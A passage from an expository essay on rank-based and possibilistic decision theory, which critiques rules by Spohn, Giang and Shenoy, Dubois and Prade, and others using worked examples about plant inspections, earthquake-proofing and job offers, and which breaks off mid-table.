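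Now suppose the homeowner stops disbelieving in an earthquake of intensity 12, so that its rank drops from 7 to 0. Its sums become (21, 0), but the result is still (1, 0). She could move every intensity from 5 to 12 to rank 0 without changing the result. This looks like an extreme case of neglect, since her assessment stays the same even though she no longer disbelieves in the total destruction of her house.

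The problem comes mostly from the assessments. By valuing intensity 4 at (2, 0), the homeowner treats it as no better than a gamble in which she believes that her house will be completely destroyed and disbelieves to rank 2 that it will escape damage. At ε = 0.1, that gamble has at most a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the house undamaged. Yet Giang and Shenoy describe intensities 1 to 5 as causing rattling doors, broken dishes and cracks in weak plaster. Few homeowners would consider such minor damage as bad as the almost certain destruction of their house.

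With these assessments, expected utility doesn't change much either. If each rank and each pair stands for the matching power of 0.1, and intensity 3 has a utility of 0.5, the homeowner's expected utility is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 (destruction) to 1 (no damage). It falls to about 0.03 when intensity 12 becomes as probable as intensity 4. The ranks don't reflect this halving, but her expected utility was already close to the bottom of the scale.

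With more sensible utility assessments, the rule responds to the rank of intensity 12. Suppose the utilities fall one step at a time from 7 at intensity 1 to 0 at intensity 8, and only stronger earthquakes have a positive disutility. With the published ranks, intensities 7 and 8 now determine the situation's value, which is (0, 3). If the rank of intensity 12 drops to 2, the value falls to (0, 2), and if the rank drops to 0, the value falls to (0, 0).

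Giang and Shenoy also infer a building standard too quickly from the value of the situation. Because that value lies between 3 and 4, they conclude that the house should withstand intensity 4. But the calculation doesn't compare designs or include their costs. A house built for intensity 4 would be at risk from an earthquake of intensity 5, which has only rank 1.

To apply the rule properly, the homeowner must treat each design as an act. Suppose a house survives intact up to the intensity it is designed for and collapses beyond it. Suppose also the cost of the work has utility (0, 4) for designs up to intensity 7, (0, 3) for intensities 8 to 10, and (0, 2) for 11 and 12. A design's utility is then the lower of the utility of its cost and the rank of a stronger earthquake.

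| Design withstands | Rank of a stronger earthquake | Utility of the cost | Utility of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | ∞ | 2 | 2 |

The homeowner should build for an intensity between 7 and 10. Protection against intensity 12 costs too much while she disbelieves in it to rank 7. If that rank dropped to 1, every weaker design would have a utility of at most 1, and she should build for 12. A rule that considered only the worst outcome would instead have her build for 12 however firmly she disbelieved in it.

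### A danger hidden by a larger one

Better assessments can't fix every case. Suppose a flood and an explosion would each destroy the plant, at a loss of 1,000,000. The flood has rank 1, the explosion has rank 2, and an inspection prevents only the explosion. Because of the flood, running the plant is worth (0, 1) with or without an inspection. The operator is therefore indifferent between the two, although an inspection that costs 1 removes an expected loss of about 100.

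The operator is indifferent even to a free inspection, although inspecting gives a better outcome if the valve would have caused an explosion and no worse outcome otherwise. If the operator later builds a flood wall, the explosion again determines the value of running the plant, and the inspection becomes worth buying. The wall doesn't change how likely the valve is to stick or what happens if it does.

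Ordinary variation in profits can hide the explosion in the same way. Suppose there is no flood, but the plant might earn a bonus of 50 from the market whether or not the operator inspects. A normal day now falls short of the best outcome, a day with the bonus, by 50 on a scale of about a million, so it is worth (0, 2) at ε = 0.01. If both kinds of day have rank 0, running and inspecting are both worth (0, 2), and the operator again has no reason to inspect.

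Giang and Shenoy acknowledge that their scale loses some distinctions. For example, if one outcome is worth (0, 5) and another (0, 3), a gamble that gives the better outcome unless a rank-2 event occurs is worth (0, 5), the same as getting the better outcome for certain. They present this as a difference between discrete and continuous scales, but it can also affect a choice about a disaster, as in the flood example.

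The main difference from von Neumann and Morgenstern is that mixing gambles can remove a strict preference. Under their axioms, an agent that prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Under the ranking axioms, indifference is preserved in such a mixture, but a strict preference can turn into indifference. Wilson's calculus avoids a similar problem by using the differences between acts in each world. That isn't possible here, because a gamble in this theory is described only by its outcomes and their ranks, without recording which outcomes two acts would bring in the same world.

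### Spohn's job offer

Spohn calls it "embarrassing" that the best outcome gets an infinite utility and the worst an infinite disutility, but he argues that both can still be outweighed. The infinity means only that a standard prospect is as good as the best outcome when the worst is ruled out completely. The plant example supports this, since the operator still runs the plant when the possible loss is 100, even though the explosion has an infinite disutility.

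He also points out that the ranks determine the unit of utility, so doubling every rank doubles every utility. The agent can't choose the unit separately, although it can in the standard theory.

Spohn applies the theory to the case of an academic who has a moderately satisfying tenured job and is offered a more exciting one. After five years, the new job leads to tenure, the best outcome, if all goes well, and to unemployment, the worst, if it doesn't. Suppose the present job is worth (0, 0), so that keeping it is as good as suspending judgement about success in the new one. The academic should then accept the offer if they believe they will succeed and decline it if they believe they will fail. Spohn finds no conflict with standard decision theory so far.

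The belief need not be firm, because the present job has a utility of 0. If unemployment would be ruinous, the academic might instead value the present job at (0, 3), and would then need to disbelieve failure to a rank above 3.

Next, Spohn supposes that the present employer hears of the offer and opens a route to promotion. The promotion is worth (0, x), with x above 0, and without it the academic keeps the present job at (0, 0). If the academic believes in the promotion with firmness n, staying is worth (0, m), where m is the lower of x and n. The academic should leave if their confidence in succeeding in the new job is greater than m.

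Spohn states this condition for every degree of confidence in the promotion, including negative ones (disbelief), but his formula doesn't support that. Suppose the academic's degree of confidence is −3 in the promotion and −1 in success in the new job. Spohn's condition favours leaving, because −1 is greater than −3. But under his formula staying is worth (0, 0), since the academic keeps the present job even without the promotion, and leaving is worth (1, 0), so the academic should stay.

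Spohn notes that the recommendation departs from standard decision theory. If the academic believes in the promotion with firmness 1, raising its utility from 1 to 100 adds nothing to the value of staying, whereas any increase would raise the expected utility. The two theories can even give opposite advice. For example, suppose ordinary utility is 1 for new tenure, 0.99 for the promotion, 0.89 for the present job and 0 for unemployment, with a 10% chance of failing in the new job and an 11% chance of missing the promotion.

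At ε = 0.1, failure in the new job has rank 1, so leaving is worth (0, 1). Missing the promotion has rank 0, and the present job is worth (0, 0), so staying is worth (0, 0) and the academic leaves. The academic thus accepts a 10% risk of the worst outcome, although staying has the higher expected utility, about 0.98 compared with 0.9. The error arises because missing the promotion is only 11% likely and would lower utility by 0.11 from the best outcome. Each number is just large enough to count as order 0, but their product, about 0.012, is of order 1.

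Spohn finds the advice in his own example plausible, but grants that in other examples "the recommendations may appear quite implausible". He adds that it may be hard to tell whether the theory is at fault or whether standard decision theory has shaped people's intuitions. This reply is somewhat persuasive in the job example, where the objection relies on averaging utilities. It is much less persuasive in the example of the operator who may skip a free inspection because of a possible flood, since people can see without probabilities or averages that preventing an explosion at no cost is better than not preventing it.

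Spohn is also dissatisfied with how little anyone has done with such theories. Standard decision theory extends to statistics, planning and games, and he counts this richness as part of its justification. He doesn't see how to translate into the alternatives even a basic idea of game theory, an equilibrium in which players randomise their moves. He knew of no applications of rank-based decision theory more extensive than his own example and the slightly more complex one with the earthquakes.

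Spohn (2025) modifies this construction in *Rank-based decision theory and conditional deontic logic*. He describes Giang and Shenoy's proposal as the only extension of ranking theory to decisions so far, although Pearl and Wilson had already proposed decision rules that use ranks, without deriving them from axioms about preference. The modification connects the theory to conditional deontic logic, the study of what is obligatory under given conditions. Spohn offers this connection as evidence that the change is fruitful, and he hopes it will also be useful to legal theory. Showing that the modified theory handles rare disasters well would require separate evidence, because any version that values a gamble by the lowest sums among its outcomes will ignore a rank-2 explosion if the gamble also includes a rank-1 flood.

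## Cautious and hopeful rules from possibility theory

In possibility theory, each world has a possibility between 0 and 1. A world has possibility 1 if the agent sees no reason to doubt it and 0 if the agent rules it out, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from ranks. At least one world must have possibility 1.

*A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (Giang and Shenoy, 2001) converts ranks into possibilities by choosing a constant c above 1 and giving a world of rank κ the possibility c^(−κ). To convert a possibility back into a rank, it takes the logarithm of the possibility to base c, reverses the sign and keeps the whole-number part. If c is 1/ε, a world of rank κ has possibility ε^κ. At ε = 0.01, ranks 0, 1 and 2 become possibilities of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, and an infinite rank becomes 0.

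Adding ranks then corresponds to multiplying possibilities, but the purely ordinal version of possibility theory, which Fargier and colleagues use, doesn't multiply. It sets the possibility of "A and B" to the smaller of the possibility of A and the possibility of B given A. If the valve sticks with possibility 0.01, and a stuck valve leads to an explosion with possibility 0.01, the explosion has possibility 0.01. Multiplying would give 0.0001, which matches the explosion's rank of 2. Giang and Shenoy consider it more realistic to assume that successive steps are independent, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. The plant examples below use 0.0001 as the explosion's possibility.

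### The two rules

The computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed a decision theory based on these grades in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, a paper from 1995. Utilities also run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If π(w) is the possibility of world w, an act f has two values:

pessimistic value = the minimum, over all worlds w, of max(1 − π(w), u(f(w)))

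optimistic value = the maximum, over all worlds w, of min(π(w), u(f(w)))

A cautious agent picks the act with the highest pessimistic value, which is high only if the act turns out well in every fairly plausible world. A hopeful agent picks the act with the highest optimistic value, which is high if the act turns out well in at least one fairly plausible world.

Take an act that has utility 1 normally and 0 in a disaster of possibility 0.2.

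| World | Possibility | Utility | max(1 − π, u) | min(π, u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disaster | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The pessimistic value is the lower of 1 and 0.8, which is 0.8. A sure outcome is worth its own utility, so the cautious agent ranks this act below a sure 0.9 and above a sure 0.7. The optimistic value is the higher of 1 and 0, which is 1, so the hopeful agent prefers the act to both sure outcomes and would do so even if the disaster had possibility 1.

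The cautious agent takes account of the disaster, but only through its possibility of 0.2. The act's value is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and it would be the same if the act's utility in the disaster were 0.5 or 0.8 instead of 0.

### The plant again

In the plant example, let a normal day have utility 1 and an explosion have utility 0. An inspection that costs 1 then has utility 1 − 1/L, where L is the loss from an explosion.

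| Loss from an explosion | Pessimistic value of running | Pessimistic value of inspecting | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | Run |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | Either |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | Inspect |

Expected utility gives the same verdicts as the pessimistic rule. When a single danger leads to the worst outcome and its possibility equals its probability p, both methods value running the plant at 1 − p. The hopeful operator runs the plant in every row, because a normal day is fully possible and has utility 1, while inspecting always costs something. If the inspection were free, the two acts would tie at 1. Fargier and colleagues say people generally prefer the pessimistic rule, since decision makers are more often cautious than adventurous.

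These verdicts depend on how the operator matches possibilities with utilities. Subtracting the possibility from 1 is one way, but *Using arguments for making decisions* (2012) allows any map that reverses the order, so what counts as "highly plausible" depends on the decision. If the operator matches a possibility of 0.0001 with a utility of 0.98, running the plant is worth 0.98, and the operator pays for the inspection even when the loss is 100. If the operator matches that possibility with 0.9999999 instead, the operator runs the plant in every row. So a cautious operator can still neglect the explosion if the map places its possibility too close to impossibility.

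The rule can also overspend on preventing harms less severe than the worst outcome. Suppose a faulty valve would cause a leak costing 10,000 at a plant whose worst possible accident would cost 1,000,000. The leak has utility 0.99 and, like the explosion, a possibility of 0.0001. Running is again worth max(0.9999, 0.99) = 0.9999, so the operator would pay up to 100 to prevent the leak, although its expected cost is only 1.

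A version that multiplies avoids this. In *Lexicographic Combinations of Preference Relations in the Context of Possibilistic Decision Theory*, Godo and Zapico give axioms for a family of pessimistic rules. One rule replaces max(1 − π, u) with 1 − π × (1 − u), which is 1 minus the world's possibility times its shortfall from the best outcome. For the leak this is 1 − 0.0001 × 0.01, or 0.999999, and the operator pays no more than 1. However, this rule requires possibilities and utilities to be real quantities, whereas Dubois and Prade needed only an order.

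### Worst-case choice

Once a disaster is fully possible, the pessimistic rule tries only to avoid the worst case. If an explosion has possibility 1, running the plant has a pessimistic value of 0, as if the explosion were certain. An inspection that costs 999,999 and avoids a loss of 1,000,000 has a utility of 0.000001, so the operator buys it because that is more than 0. At ε = 0.01, an explosion with a probability of 1 in 50 has rank 0 and therefore possibility 1, so the operator would spend 999,999 to remove an expected loss of 20,000.

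If the agent knows nothing, every world has possibility 1, and the pessimistic rule reduces to the statistician Abraham Wald's worst-case criterion, which compares acts only by their worst outcomes. Fargier and Perny describe the rule as a weighted extension of Wald's.

This kind of caution can be fatal. The patient whose only treatment will probably fail could take it and still die, with side effects as well. Because this worst outcome is fully possible, treatment has a pessimistic value of 0, and the cautious patient refuses it. If recovery has possibility 0.01, treatment has an optimistic value of 0.01. Untreated death has a utility of only about 0.000001 if death is three orders of magnitude worse than the side effects. The hopeful patient therefore accepts the treatment, which is also the choice that maximizes expected utility.

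### The drowning effect

Each rule reduces an act to a single term, either the lowest or the highest. Two acts with the same deciding term therefore tie, even if one is worse everywhere else. Researchers call this the drowning effect.

Suppose the plant's product may sell badly or well, with both outcomes fully possible, and a free inspection would prevent an explosion that has possibility 0.2.

| World | Possibility | Utility without inspection | Utility with inspection |
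|---|---|---|---|
| Valve sound, weak market | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Valve sound, strong market | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Valve faulty, strong market | 0.2 | 0 (explosion) | 0.9 |

Both acts have a pessimistic value of 0.4, from the weak market, and an optimistic value of 0.9, from the strong one, so neither rule gives the operator a reason to inspect. Even if skipping the inspection also lowered profits in a strong market to 0.5, the two pessimistic values would still be equal.

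If a small charge for the inspection lowers utility by 0.001, inspecting has a pessimistic value of 0.399, and the cautious operator now strictly prefers to skip it. Yet if the three worlds have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, expected utility is about 0.70 with the inspection and 0.52 without it. The operator is so concerned about the weak market that they won't accept any loss there to prevent an explosion.

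An explosion with utility 0 determines an act's pessimistic value only if 1 − π is lower than the terms from all the other worlds. A disaster of possibility 0.2 therefore affects that value only if the act's utility is above 0.8 in every fully possible world. The rule suits a plant with steady profits much better than one whose ordinary bad days are quite bad.

*Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which someone running a startup chooses between saving money and advertising. One plan guarantees a utility of at least 0.5. The other includes a course of events, with possibility 0.2, that ends at a utility of 0.3. The cautious and hopeful rules both assign 0.5 to each plan.

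Ties are common because there are far fewer values than gambles. Weng (2012), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, gives a formula for the number of distinct gambles, which yields 61,051 for five outcomes and eleven grades of possibility. If utilities use the same eleven grades, the pessimistic rule has only eleven values for these gambles. The worst outcome is fully possible in 14,641 of them, so they all have a value of 0, regardless of their other outcomes.

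### Looking past the first tie

The usual repair is to compare further terms when the deciding term leaves a tie, using either leximin or leximax. Leximin sorts each list of numbers from lowest to highest and compares the lists at the first place where they differ. Leximax does the same after sorting from highest to lowest.

Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, combine the two. To refine the pessimistic rule, the agent writes down 1 − π and the utility for each world, with the larger number first, and compares these pairs by leximax. It then arranges each act's worlds from the worst pair to the best, and the first difference between the acts settles the choice. With the free inspection, the pairs are as follows:

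| Place | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Second | (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| Third | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.8) |

The acts tie in the first place, and inspecting wins in the second.

The refinement also helps when one disaster keeps another from affecting the choice. In the earlier example, a flood of rank 1 made the operator indifferent to inspecting for an explosion of rank 2. The flood now has possibility 0.01, and its term of 0.99 is the lowest for both acts. The second-lowest term is 0.9999 for running without an inspection, because of the explosion, and 0.999999 for inspecting, because a normal day then costs 1. The operator therefore inspects, and would pay up to 100 to do so, which is exactly the expected loss that the inspection removes.

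The refinement only breaks ties, so it keeps every strict preference of the original rule. The cautious operator still skips the inspection that lowers utility by 0.001 in a weak market, and still pays 999,999 when an explosion is fully possible. The hopeful operator now takes free precautions but still won't pay for one in the plant example.

Weng's refinement extends Giang and Shenoy's rule, which measures utility in pairs of grades. Ben Amor and colleagues object that Weng's refinement merges similar courses of events within a plan, so some of the drowning effect remains.

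### Expected utility with widely spaced numbers

Fargier and Sabbadin want a rule that satisfies strict dominance: if one act is at least as good as another in every world and better in some possible world, the agent should prefer it. The possibilistic rules and order-of-magnitude expected utility violate strict dominance, but the refined rules satisfy it. They also show that each refined rule is equivalent to maximising expected utility with special probabilities and utilities.

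The construction replaces each grade α with a number φ(α), and spaces these numbers so widely that smaller terms can never outweigh a larger one. In the pessimistic case, it applies φ both to a world's possibility and to its shortfall from the best outcome. The pessimistic value of an act is 1 minus the largest value of min(π, shortfall) among its worlds. Call that largest value α for act f, and let it be a smaller number, α′, for act g. Some world then has both a possibility and a shortfall of at least α under f, so it contributes at least φ(α)² to f's expected loss. Under g, each world has at least one grade no higher than α′, so it contributes at most φ(α′). If there are n worlds, g is sure to have the lower expected loss when

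φ(α)² > n × φ(α′).

(The numbers for the worlds must also be divided by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This doesn't affect the comparison when both acts use the same worlds.)

For the three worlds with uncertain markets, these numbers are far enough apart:

| Grade | Number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.601 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.0001 |

The explosion has possibility 0.2 and a shortfall of 1, and it contributes 0.0001 × 1 to the expected loss. The operator inspects if the inspection is free, because it removes this loss. But if the inspection lowers utility by 0.001, the shortfall in a weak market rises from 0.6 to 0.601, and its contribution rises from 0.02 to 0.3. Preventing the explosion can't make up for that increase.

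So although the refined rule is formally an expected utility rule, the operator's actual probabilities and losses need not resemble these numbers, which would fit someone who regards a slightly worse market as a calamity and the explosion as a remote chance. The theorem does establish that the operator's choices are consistent in the way an expected utility maximiser's are, which includes always taking free precautions.

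The numbers can also be so small that a computer's rounding changes the result. In an example by Ben Amor and colleagues, grades of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.2, 0.001, 10^−10 and 10^−91. When they tested plans of several steps, fewer than 80% of the plans that the numerical version ranked best were also best under the exact lexicographic comparison, because the computer rounded the products.

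### A sure loss against a chance of a million

Giang and Shenoy object to the axiom behind the pessimistic rule. The axiom requires an agent to regard a gamble as no worse if some of its outcomes become less possible and none becomes more so. It implies that a sure loss of $1,000 is at least as good as their gamble between losing $1,000 and gaining $1,000,000, because the sure loss is more precise. In their later paper, they note that the pessimistic rule ranks the two options equally, since both have the value of the worst outcome. They find it unreasonable to be indifferent between a certain loss and a chance of escaping it. They argue that having more information about an outcome is not in itself a reason to prefer it.

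Critics also complain that the theory gives no guidance on whether to be cautious or hopeful. In expected utility theory, everyone can use the same rule because the utility function captures each person's attitude to risk. Under the possibilistic approach, agents must first classify themselves as cautious or hopeful, and some may not know how. Supporters can reply that a person's choices reveal their attitude. *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* gives Savage-style conditions on preferences between acts under which someone chooses by one rule or the other, so an observer could test for them. Such a test would identify cautious people, but it wouldn't show that they are right to refuse the gamble.

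A better answer to the example is to let a cautious agent break ties with the optimistic rule, which favours the gamble because the million is fully possible. Fargier and Sabbadin's refinement also favours the gamble, because it is better in the world where it pays and no worse in the other. Godo and Zapico prove that Giang and Shenoy's own rule amounts to a pessimistic comparison with an optimistic tie-break, although Giang and Shenoy had suspected that no such combination would match it.

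But a tie-break doesn't help if the sure loss is $999, because that is slightly better than the worst outcome and the pessimistic rule strictly prefers it to the gamble. The rule does so even though the gamble has an expected gain of $499,500 if its two outcomes are equally probable. Giang and Shenoy's agent takes the gamble as long as it regards losing $999 as worse than suspending judgement between the best and worst outcomes. In Godo and Zapico's reconstruction, all outcomes that bad have a pessimistic utility of 0, so the sure loss and the gamble tie, and the optimistic comparison breaks the tie.

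## Why many small risks do not add up in ranks

In the examples so far, the plant has had only one or two ways to explode. A real plant has many valves, pumps and tanks, and one inspection may cover them all. Suppose there are 1,000 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an explosion. An explosion costs 100, even if several hazards strike together, and an inspection that costs 1 removes every hazard.

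If 1,000 independent hazards each have a probability of 0.0001, each has rank 2 at ε = 0.01, because 0.0001 = ε². Under the minimum law, the rank of a disjunction is the lowest rank among its disjuncts, so "at least one hazard strikes" also has rank 2. Its probability, however, is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%.

| Independent hazards | Probability of an explosion | Expected loss | Rank of "some explosion" | Expected utility | Wilson's calculus |
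|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 2 | Run | Run |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.995 | 2 | Run, barely | Run |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.5 | 2 | Inspect | Run |
| 10,000 | 63% | 63 | 2 | Inspect | Run |

In Wilson's calculus, running the plant is worth (+, 2) × (−, −1) = (−, 1) in every row, and inspecting is worth (−, 0). The operator therefore refuses to pay 1 for an inspection even in the last row, where an explosion is more likely than not. A definite recommendation to skip an inspection was always correct when there was only one danger, but it can be wrong when there are many.

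The other rules built on ranks do no better, because they also recommend running the plant. On Giang and Shenoy's scale, running is worth (0, 2) and inspecting (0, 1). Under the cautious rule from possibility theory, running is worth 0.9999 and inspecting 0.99. The belief-only rule and likely dominance would recommend running even if the loss were far larger.

Ranks also understate how often hazards strike together. Two independent hazards of rank 2 have a joint rank of 4, which corresponds to a probability of at most 1 in 100 million. That is right for any one pair, but 1,000 such hazards form 499,500 pairs, and the probability that at least two hazards strike is about 0.5%.

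### One hazard over many days

The risk from a single hazard can build up in the same way. If a valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an explosion each day, the probability of an explosion within 10,000 days, or about 27 years, is 63%. The rank of "the plant explodes on some day" is still 2. A repair that costs 50 and makes the valve safe for the whole period would remove an expected loss of 63, but someone following Wilson's calculus would leave the valve alone.

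The length of the period doesn't matter if the operator pays for safety one day at a time. An inspection that costs 1 and protects the plant for one day removes an expected loss of 0.01, so the operator should skip it today and on every later day. The mistake arises when one payment covers many exposures, because the operator then compares the whole payment with, in effect, a single exposure.

The operator can get around this by dividing the payment instead of adding up the risks. Spread over 10,000 days, the repair costs 0.005 a day, which is (−, 2) at ε = 0.01. The daily risk is (−, 1), which is worse, so the operator buys the repair. The same method works for the 1,000 hazards, since the inspection costs 0.001 per hazard. But the hazards have to be similar, and the operator has to know how many there are. The method also slightly overstates the danger when the plant can explode only once.

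### Why Wilson's theorem still holds

Wilson proved that a definite preference in the calculus agrees with expected utility on every numerical reading of the ranks. The plant with 1,000 hazards looks like a counterexample because each hazard has probability exactly ε² and the loss is exactly 1/ε.

The explanation is that, in the theorem, Wilson counts one quantity as greater than another if it is greater for every sufficiently small ε. How small ε must be depends on the two quantities. With 1,000 hazards, the expected loss is slightly less than 1,000 × ε² × 1/ε, or 1,000ε, which falls below the inspection's cost of 1 once ε is about 0.001.

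| ε | Probability of each hazard | Loss from an explosion | Expected loss from 1,000 hazards | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.5 | Inspect |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | Just under 1 | Run, barely |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | 0.1 | Run |

Each row describes a different plant, with rarer hazards and a larger loss than the row above. The theorem holds for plants far enough down the table, but the operator's plant is in the top row. With 1 million hazards, ε would have to be below about 1 in 1 million, so no ordinary value of ε is small enough for every number of hazards.

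Reconverting the operator's figures with a smaller ε doesn't help either. At ε = 0.001, a hazard of 1 in 10,000 has rank 1 and a loss of 100 has order 0, so running the plant is still worth (−, 1) and the operator still skips the inspection. At ε = 0.00001, every quantity has order 0 and the calculus no longer settles the choice. The calculus doesn't favor the inspection at any value of ε, because it gives 1,000 hazards the same value as one, and removing one hazard isn't worth 1.

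Roughly 1/ε hazards of the same rank amount to one event of the next lower rank. At ε = 0.01, a hundred hazards of rank 2 are about as dangerous as one of rank 1. The minimum law is therefore fairly safe for an operator with a handful of hazards, but not for one with thousands.

### The lottery paradox

The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961, is a similar problem about belief. *Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2004) discusses a version in which more than a million people each buy a ticket and one ticket wins. Each player has a probability above 0.99999 of losing, so someone who believes anything that probable believes of each player that they will lose. If this person also believes whatever follows logically from their beliefs, they believe that everyone will lose, which contradicts their knowledge that someone will win.

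A stricter threshold doesn't remove the paradox. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) points out that if belief requires a probability of 1 − ε, a lottery with 1/ε tickets (rounded up) produces the same contradiction.

With 10,000 hazards at the plant, the operator can be 99.99% sure of each one that it won't strike, but only 37% sure that none will. In ranking theory, if every hazard has a rank above 0, so does their disjunction, so an operator who believes of each hazard that it won't strike must also believe that the plant won't explode. These beliefs are consistent because, unlike a lottery that must have a winner, the plant could have no hazard that strikes. But the belief that the plant won't explode is more likely false than true.

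In a genuine lottery, ranks exaggerate the individual risks instead. Suppose the manufacturer reports that exactly one of the plant's 10,000 valves is defective and will explode, and the operator has no idea which. At least one world must have rank 0, and the operator has no reason to distinguish between the valves, so for every valve, the claim that it is defective has rank 0. Now suppose the operator can check valve 17 alone at a cost of 1. If the operator compares checking with not checking world by world, Wilson's calculus recommends the check, even though it removes an expected loss of only 0.01.

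In a lottery with 100 tickets and ε = 0.01, rounding the probabilities one at a time would give every ticket rank 1. The result isn't a ranking function, because some world must have rank 0. A lottery with the same number of tickets, 1/ε, causes the contradiction in *Probabilistic Acceptance*.

One response is to let the threshold for belief depend on the stakes and give up the requirement that beliefs be closed under logic. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) argues that if the stakes never exceed 10 to 1, a probability above 0.9 is practically equivalent to certainty, and one below 0.1 to impossibility. The operator risks 100 to save 1, so the cut-off for ignoring a risk is about 1 in 100. The probability of each hazard is well below that, but with 1,000 hazards, the probability that at least one strikes is above it. An operator who checks both probabilities against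 the cut-off can ignore any single hazard and still pay for the inspection.

This works, but the operator can no longer combine accepted statements freely, which is much of the appeal of using beliefs rather than probabilities. Another response is to accept a probable statement only if it is consistent with everything accepted so far. *Probabilistic Acceptance* shows that the result then depends on the order in which someone considers the statements. In a lottery, they accept that each ticket loses until they reach the last one, and conclude that it wins. An operator looking for the defective valve would conclude that it was the last one on the list.

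### When likely beliefs fit together

Some probability distributions avoid the paradox. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) study an agent that believes every proposition whose probability reaches a threshold between 1/2 and 1. They assume finitely many worlds, each with a positive probability. They prove that some threshold gives the agent a logically closed set of beliefs, including at least one that isn't a logical truth, if and only if the distribution has a "step". A distribution has a step if some world is more probable than all the less likely worlds combined, and there is at least one less likely world.

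Their example has four worlds with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. There is a step at the most likely world, because 0.6 is greater than the remaining 0.4, and another at the second, because 0.3 is greater than the remaining 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent believes that the most likely world is the real one. With a threshold of 0.9, it believes only that the real one is among the two most likely.

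The plant with 1,000 independent hazards also has a step, because the world where none of them strikes has a probability of 0.905, more than all the others combined. With a threshold of 0.9, the operator can consistently believe that there will be no explosion, along with everything that logically follows from it. Skipping the inspection is still a mistake, because these beliefs leave out a 9.5% chance of an explosion.

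The belief also depends on how finely the worlds are described. Flaminio and colleagues show that if an agent's strongest belief is true in n worlds, its probability must be greater than n/(n + 1). Suppose the operator adds the results of ten coin tosses to the description of each world. "No explosion" is now true in 1,024 worlds, so it needs a probability above 0.999 to be the strongest belief. With 1,000 hazards its probability is too low, even though the coins have nothing to do with the valves.

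### Big-stepped probabilities

A stronger condition, that the distribution be big-stepped, limits the error from the minimum law itself. In such a distribution, every world is more probable than all the less likely worlds together, and no two worlds are equally likely. Paul Snow introduced these distributions as atomic bound systems. In *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases* (1999), Benferhat, Dubois and Prade named them big-stepped and used them to interpret default rules, such as "birds generally fly", without infinitesimal probabilities.

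The original plant with one valve meets this condition. Its three possible worlds have probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and each is more probable than all the less probable worlds combined.

In such a distribution, a proposition is less than twice as probable as the most likely world where it is true, because the other worlds where it is true have a smaller total probability. Taking the largest probability instead of the sum therefore understates the proposition's probability by less than a factor of two. Suppose every accident would cause the same loss, and Wilson's calculus definitely recommends skipping an inspection that would prevent them all. The guarantee for single dangers implies that the most likely accident has an expected loss below the cost of the inspection, so all the accidents together have an expected loss below twice that cost. Skipping the inspection could still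 be a mistake, but the net expected loss would be less than the cost of the inspection.

The requirement that no two worlds be equally likely is essential. Dubois and Fargier (2012), in *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations*, use a broader definition of "big-stepped" that allows ties. Suppose a plant has a 90% chance of a normal day and 1,000 mutually exclusive accidents, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This distribution is big-stepped under the broader definition, because the normal day is more likely than all the accidents combined and no world is less likely than an accident. Yet the accidents have a total probability of 10%. Even a uniform distribution qualifies, though Dubois and Fargier call it "a matter of discussion" whether it really deserves the name.

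Dubois and Fargier's main results show that few orderings can combine features of ranks and probability. The minimum law implies a negligibility principle for mutually exclusive propositions, which says that if B and C are each less plausible than A, then so is "B or C". Probability can violate this principle. An accident with a probability of 15 in 100,000 is more probable than either of two others with probabilities of 10 in 100,000 each, but less probable than the two together. Dubois and Fargier prove that if a full ordering of propositions satisfies the principle and, like probability, ignores whatever two propositions share when comparing them, then nearly all possible worlds must differ in plausibility, with ties possible only among the three least plausible.

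### When rarer accidents are also worse

The order-of-magnitude rule is unsafe even with a big-stepped distribution if the losses differ. Suppose one inspection, again costing 1, would prevent three mutually exclusive accidents.

| Accident | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Value in Wilson's calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spill | 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.5 | (+, 1) × (−, 0) = (−, 1) |
| Fire | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | (+, 2) × (−, −1) = (−, 1) |
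| Explosion | 1 in 1 million | 500,000 | 0.5 | (+, 3) × (−, −2) = (−, 1) |

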